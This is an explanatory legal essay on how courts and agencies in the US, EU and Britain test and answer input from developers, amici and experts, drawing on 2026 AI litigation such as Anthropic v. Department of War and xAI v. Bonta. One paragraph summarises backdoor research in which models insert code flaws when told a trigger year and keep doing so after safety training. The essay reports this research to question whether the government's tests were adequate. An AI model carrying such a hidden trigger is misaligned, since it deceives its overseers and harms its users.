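The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the requirement in 1981 because carmakers planned to fit most cars with belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, partly because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags.

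Under *State Farm*, a court can set aside a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or adopted a rule too implausible to be the product of expertise. The court doesn't decide whether a different rule would have been better.

The duty to answer significant comments follows from the same idea. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), the Food and Drug Administration had ordered fish smokers to heat their fish enough to prevent botulism. Commenters warned that this would make smoked whitefish impossible to sell. The agency never replied, and an appeals court refused to enforce the rule against whitefish, without having to decide whether the commenters were right.

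A court can block a rule because the agency did not adequately answer a comment, as in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had set pollution limits for power plants and factories in 23 states, based on which controls would be cost-effective across the group. Commenters asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the limits were already suspended in 12 of the states because of other lawsuits. Five justices blocked the limits while the litigation continued, because the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. The four dissenters thought that commenters had barely raised the point and that the agency's method did not depend on the number of states.

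A rule on frontier AI could fail in the same way. Suppose an agency orders a government laboratory to test every frontier model within 30 days. A developer comments that the laboratory can test four models a month and that companies released ten last month. If the agency doesn't address the backlog in the final rule, a court could block the rule even if the tests are excellent. If the developer had merely claimed that the rule would harm innovation, the agency could safely have ignored the comment.

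Companies are better placed than their critics to enforce this duty. A developer that must pay for a test can easily show that the rule injures it, which gives it the right to sue. A safety group that considers the test too weak must show a concrete injury to its members, and a judge may find the risk of a future accident too speculative. Agencies therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit from a developer than from a safety group. This fits Love's finding that agencies often cite comments from well-resourced groups without following them.

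Winning such a lawsuit may bring only a delay, because courts often send a rule back for a better explanation and the agency can then adopt the same rule again. That delay may be enough for a company whose model will be obsolete within a year. Critics of the duty also argue that agencies spend so long preparing for court that they avoid making rules at all.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reading persuasive, but they no longer have to accept it just because the statute is ambiguous.

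Agencies keep more freedom on questions of fact. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The agency in that case had predicted that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no significant radiation. Forecasts about what an AI model could help an attacker do are similarly uncertain.

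Suppose Congress requires tests for any model that can "materially assist" a cyberattack. One developer argues that repeating public information is not material assistance. Another argues that its model is harmless because it completed only 5% of the attacks in a trial. A judge would decide the first argument independently, but would review the second only to check whether the agency had reasonably assessed the evidence.

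A developer that loses an argument about a word's meaning at the agency can make it again in court with a fresh chance of winning. This gives it a reason to present disagreements about policy as disagreements about law. Safety groups can do the same if they have the right to sue. Congress can limit the problem by expressly letting the agency define a term or set a threshold. A court then checks mainly that the agency stayed within that power and used it reasonably. Developers and their critics therefore have good reason to examine such clauses in any federal AI bill.

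### Measures that avoid these duties

Most federal measures on frontier AI have not gone through notice and comment, and several would be hard to challenge in court:

- The AI Action Plan set priorities without binding any company.
- Developers can refuse to follow the voluntary testing framework that the White House finished in August 2026, so it creates no legal obligation for a court to review.
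- Executive Order 14409 came from the president, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act.
- The Commerce Department imposed the June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models under its export powers. The main export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts such decisions from notice and comment and from the usual form of court review.

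The main exception was the department's unfinished 2024 proposal for quarterly reports.

Some of these exemptions have good reasons behind them. Publishing a proposal to restrict a dangerous model, then waiting 60 days for comments, could give an attacker time to steal the model. The case for secrecy is weaker for a general testing framework, which officials can discuss without revealing any model's weaknesses. A voluntary framework can also work much like a rule if companies fear that refusing would lose them contracts or bring export controls. They would then have to comply in practice, but nobody would have a right to an explanation.

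States may fill part of this gap. New York's administrative procedure law requires an agency that adopts a rule to publish an assessment of the comments and explain why it rejected significant alternatives. If the state's new AI oversight office uses its power to write rules, developers and their critics should get the reasoned answers they have rarely received from the federal government.

### The European Union and Britain

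Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. The treaties also require the Commission to consult widely. But the reasons for a general rule can be brief, and people who answer a consultation have no general right to a reply.

European courts have imposed stricter duties where officials rely on experts. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty. The Commission refused because an expert group advised that a European microscope would do. The Court of Justice overturned the decision because the experts lacked knowledge of the relevant sciences, the university had not had a proper hearing, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate.

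In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a lower EU court allowed officials to depart from their own scientific committee's opinion only if they gave reasons of at least equal scientific quality. Officials thus owe a more careful answer to an official scientific adviser than to a company or campaign group that comments.

Neither duty clearly applies to the Code of Practice, whose drafters did not have to answer participants. Challenging the code in court would also be difficult, because EU courts review only acts with legal effects. Private parties must usually show that an act concerns them directly, and often individually. Campaign groups find this particularly hard to show.

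Those groups can complain to the European Ombudsman instead, as two did about the Commission's consultants. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened a separate inquiry into possible discrepancies over energy data in the code. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Ombudsman can examine the Commission's files and recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

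British courts require consultations to be fair, using principles from a 1985 case about school closures, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*:

1. Officials must consult while they are still forming their proposals.
2. They must explain the proposals well enough for people to respond intelligently.
3. They must allow adequate time.
4. They must conscientiously take the responses into account.

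These principles, which the Supreme Court endorsed in 2014, can have practical consequences. In 2007 Greenpeace persuaded the High Court that the government's consultation on new nuclear power stations had been seriously flawed, partly because it gave people too little information about cost and waste. The government consulted again and reached the same decision in 2008.

The *Gunning* principles are stronger than US law in one respect, because they require officials to consult before making up their minds. An American agency may propose a finished rule and still comply with the law if it answers the comments. But British officials don't have to answer each significant point, and they have no general duty to consult. When a duty exists, it usually comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice. If the government presented a frontier AI bill to Parliament without consulting anyone,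 a court would not strike down the resulting act for that reason.

### Expert witnesses and amicus briefs

US courts screen expert testimony much more strictly than agencies screen comments. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on enough facts and applies reliable methods properly. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a method can be tested, how often it produces errors, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether the field accepts it.

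An expert hired to testify must usually give the other side a written report before trial, with the reasons for each opinion, the expert's fee and a list of recent cases in which the expert testified. The other side can then question the expert under oath. A developer's engineer who claimed that a safety test had no false alarms would have to say how many models the company tried and whether it left out any results. A financial interest alone doesn't exclude a witness, but the judge or jury hears about it.

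Amicus briefs avoid most of the checks on expert testimony. Nobody swears to their contents or cross-examines their writers. In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), the legal scholar Allison Orr Larsen examined how Supreme Court justices use factual claims from these briefs. Some claims had no source, and others came from research that the group filing the brief had paid for. In one case about employee privacy, the Court cited an industry brief for the claim that more than 88% of US companies check their workers' backgrounds. Larsen could not find the source of that figure.

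Such briefs are defensible because a lawsuit between two parties may affect thousands of others, and a judge who hears only from the parties may overlook them. Most briefs also contain legal arguments, which judges can check for themselves. The danger is greatest when a brief supplies a technical fact that neither party has investigated.

Disclosure rules for amicus briefs are narrow. Under the federal appeals rules in force when the main AI briefs were filed in spring 2026, an amicus had to disclose whether a party had helped write or pay for the brief and name any outside funders, but not its own members. The disclosure statement in a brief by Industry Trade Associations (2026) covers parent companies and owners of 10% or more. That reveals little about a trade association, which gets its money from members rather than shareholders. Amazon and Google are members of the Computer & Communications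 Industry Association, one of the four groups behind the brief. Both have invested in Anthropic, the company the brief supported.

### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

That brief was part of a dispute that led to two conflicting rulings in 2026. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk. The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

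The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic in the main round of argument at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They came from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, trade associations, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges, among others. One brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government. The court turned away two others who sought to participate, one of whom had asked too late.

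The docket gives word counts for 14 of the 15 amicus briefs, and those 14 total about 60,000 words. The government also had to answer Anthropic in its brief of fewer than 13,000 words, so it could not have rebutted every factual claim in the amicus briefs. This resembles the information overload that Wagner feared in agency rulemaking, except that a court has no duty to respond to an amicus.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused the supply chain statute (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

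Lin quoted two outside briefs in the part of her order headed "The Undisputed Facts". In one, trade associations described cancelled contracts and their members' fear of similar treatment. In the other, 38 people who worked for major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Lin later wrote that such briefs "reinforce" her conclusion that the measures would deter people from speaking.

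The briefs probably made little difference to the result, because Anthropic had offered its own evidence that the measures discouraged speech and the government did not contest the point. Still, the court included unsworn statements by interested outsiders in its account of the facts, which is the practice that worries Larsen.

Microsoft also filed a brief for Anthropic in California. It was not a neutral observer, because it had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in the company. In her analysis of Anthropic's claims, Lin cited neither Microsoft nor the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the free-speech group filed with organisations including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute. However, a judge can learn from a brief without citing it.

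Sworn statements from Anthropic's own executives had much more influence. The government had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The executives explained that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the department and its contractors tested each new version first. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped relying on the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version.

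Lin thought this mistake showed why Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the decision. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit. She held that the government must show a company the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply in writing before labelling it a security risk, unless there is a real emergency. A developer's expertise is most useful before the decision, when it can still prevent an error.

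Lin was more careful with the executives' evidence when she reviewed the department's reasoning under the *State Farm* test, because a court applying that test normally looks only at the material the agency had when it decided. She used one executive's statement as background on the technology and added that her conclusion did not depend on it. This rule explains why companies send agencies so much material before a decision, since a court may not consider evidence they first submit in a lawsuit.

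The department failed the test even when judged by its own documents. The statute required it to consider milder measures, but it apparently had not. The official negotiating the contract with Anthropic assessed the risk, instead of the intelligence official named in the regulations. The day after the formal designation, the negotiating official told the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that national security was a pretext.

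Lin's findings about the technology deserve less confidence than her findings about the department's conduct. She accepted that the existing tests were adequate because the government had not disputed it, and no independent expert testified. Anthropic's own research gives some reason to doubt that the tests were adequate. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A government expert could have asked whether the department's tests would find such a trigger. Raising that question would not have shown that Anthropic planned to plant one, and Lin saw no basis for believing that it did.

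The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the second statute. Its April *Order* (2026) listed the outside briefs among the material considered, but the judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military decisions during a war.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statutes differ in wording. The statute at issue in California covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one at issue in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks,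 whatever the company's motives.

Under that reading, Anthropic's inability to change a model after delivery matters much less, because the restrictions are already in it. Both courts interpreted the statutory wording for themselves, as *Loper Bright* requires, and their results differed more because of the words "adversary" and "manipulate" than because of any disagreement about how Claude works.

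The courts also disagreed about the value of hearing from the company. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes the majority as finding that an earlier chance to respond "would not have affected" the decision. Lin had refused to assume this about the designation before her. The majority's approach could weaken the right to respond, because a determined official can always claim that no argument would have helped. But if a case depends only on the meaning of a statute, more evidence from the company might not change the outcome.

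Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Despite losing in California, the government can still keep Claude out of defence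 contracts for now.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

Anthropic won its California case largely because it gave specific evidence that the government did not contradict. xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California disclosure law, has so far failed partly because its evidence was too general. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it.

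xAI argued that the law would reveal trade secrets, take its property without compensation and force it to speak. In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The company had not shown how its own datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made the general claim less convincing.

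A company that claims a trade secret may have to describe it to prove that it exists. Courts can reduce this problem by letting the company file evidence under seal, so that the judge and the other side's lawyers see it but the public doesn't. An agency could ask for the same kind of detail from a developer that says only that a rule would expose trade secrets.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. An agency that promises secrecy too readily may therefore have to pay compensation if it later shows the evidence to independent experts. The compensation question is harder under AB 2013 because the law also covers systems that companies released before it existed.

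Bernal also had to decide how much weight to give a submission to the legislature. xAI argued that California wanted to influence what AI models say, and quoted a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) shows that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation's arguments for the bill. Bernal pointed out that no legislator had said it and that it was not in the law. He relied on the law's text instead, and found that it gave consumers information for choosing between AI products.

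This approach stops an opponent from attributing one supporter's motives to a whole legislature. It also means a developer cannot expect a court to adopt its letter about a bill as the official explanation of the law, so a lobbyist who wants a particular meaning needs to get it into the bill's text.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had not published a ruling by 28 November. Bernal decided only that xAI was unlikely to win on the evidence it had offered, so the company could still succeed with a better record.

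### The forums compared

| Forum | Who may speak | Disclosure of interests | Testing of claims | Duty to reply | Who can challenge the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US notice and comment | Anyone | No general requirement | Agency staff and rival commenters | Yes, to significant comments | Anyone whom the rule injures |
| US voluntary framework | Whomever officials consult | No general requirement | At officials' discretion | No | Usually nobody |
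| EU Code of Practice | Eligible participants, with extra meetings for providers | Partial, through the EU's lobby register | Informal review by the expert drafters | No | Difficult in court; the Ombudsman can investigate complaints |
| UK government consultation | Usually anyone | No general requirement | Officials | No, but officials must consider responses conscientiously | People with a sufficient interest in the decision |
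| Expert witness in a US federal court | Witnesses called by a party or the judge | Hired experts list their fee and recent cases | Rule 702 and cross-examination | No, but without a jury the judge must state findings | The parties |
| Amicus brief in a US federal appeals court | Outsiders with the parties' consent or the court's permission | Ownership and some funding, but not members' payments | Rarely, unless a party responds | No | The parties, but not the amicus |
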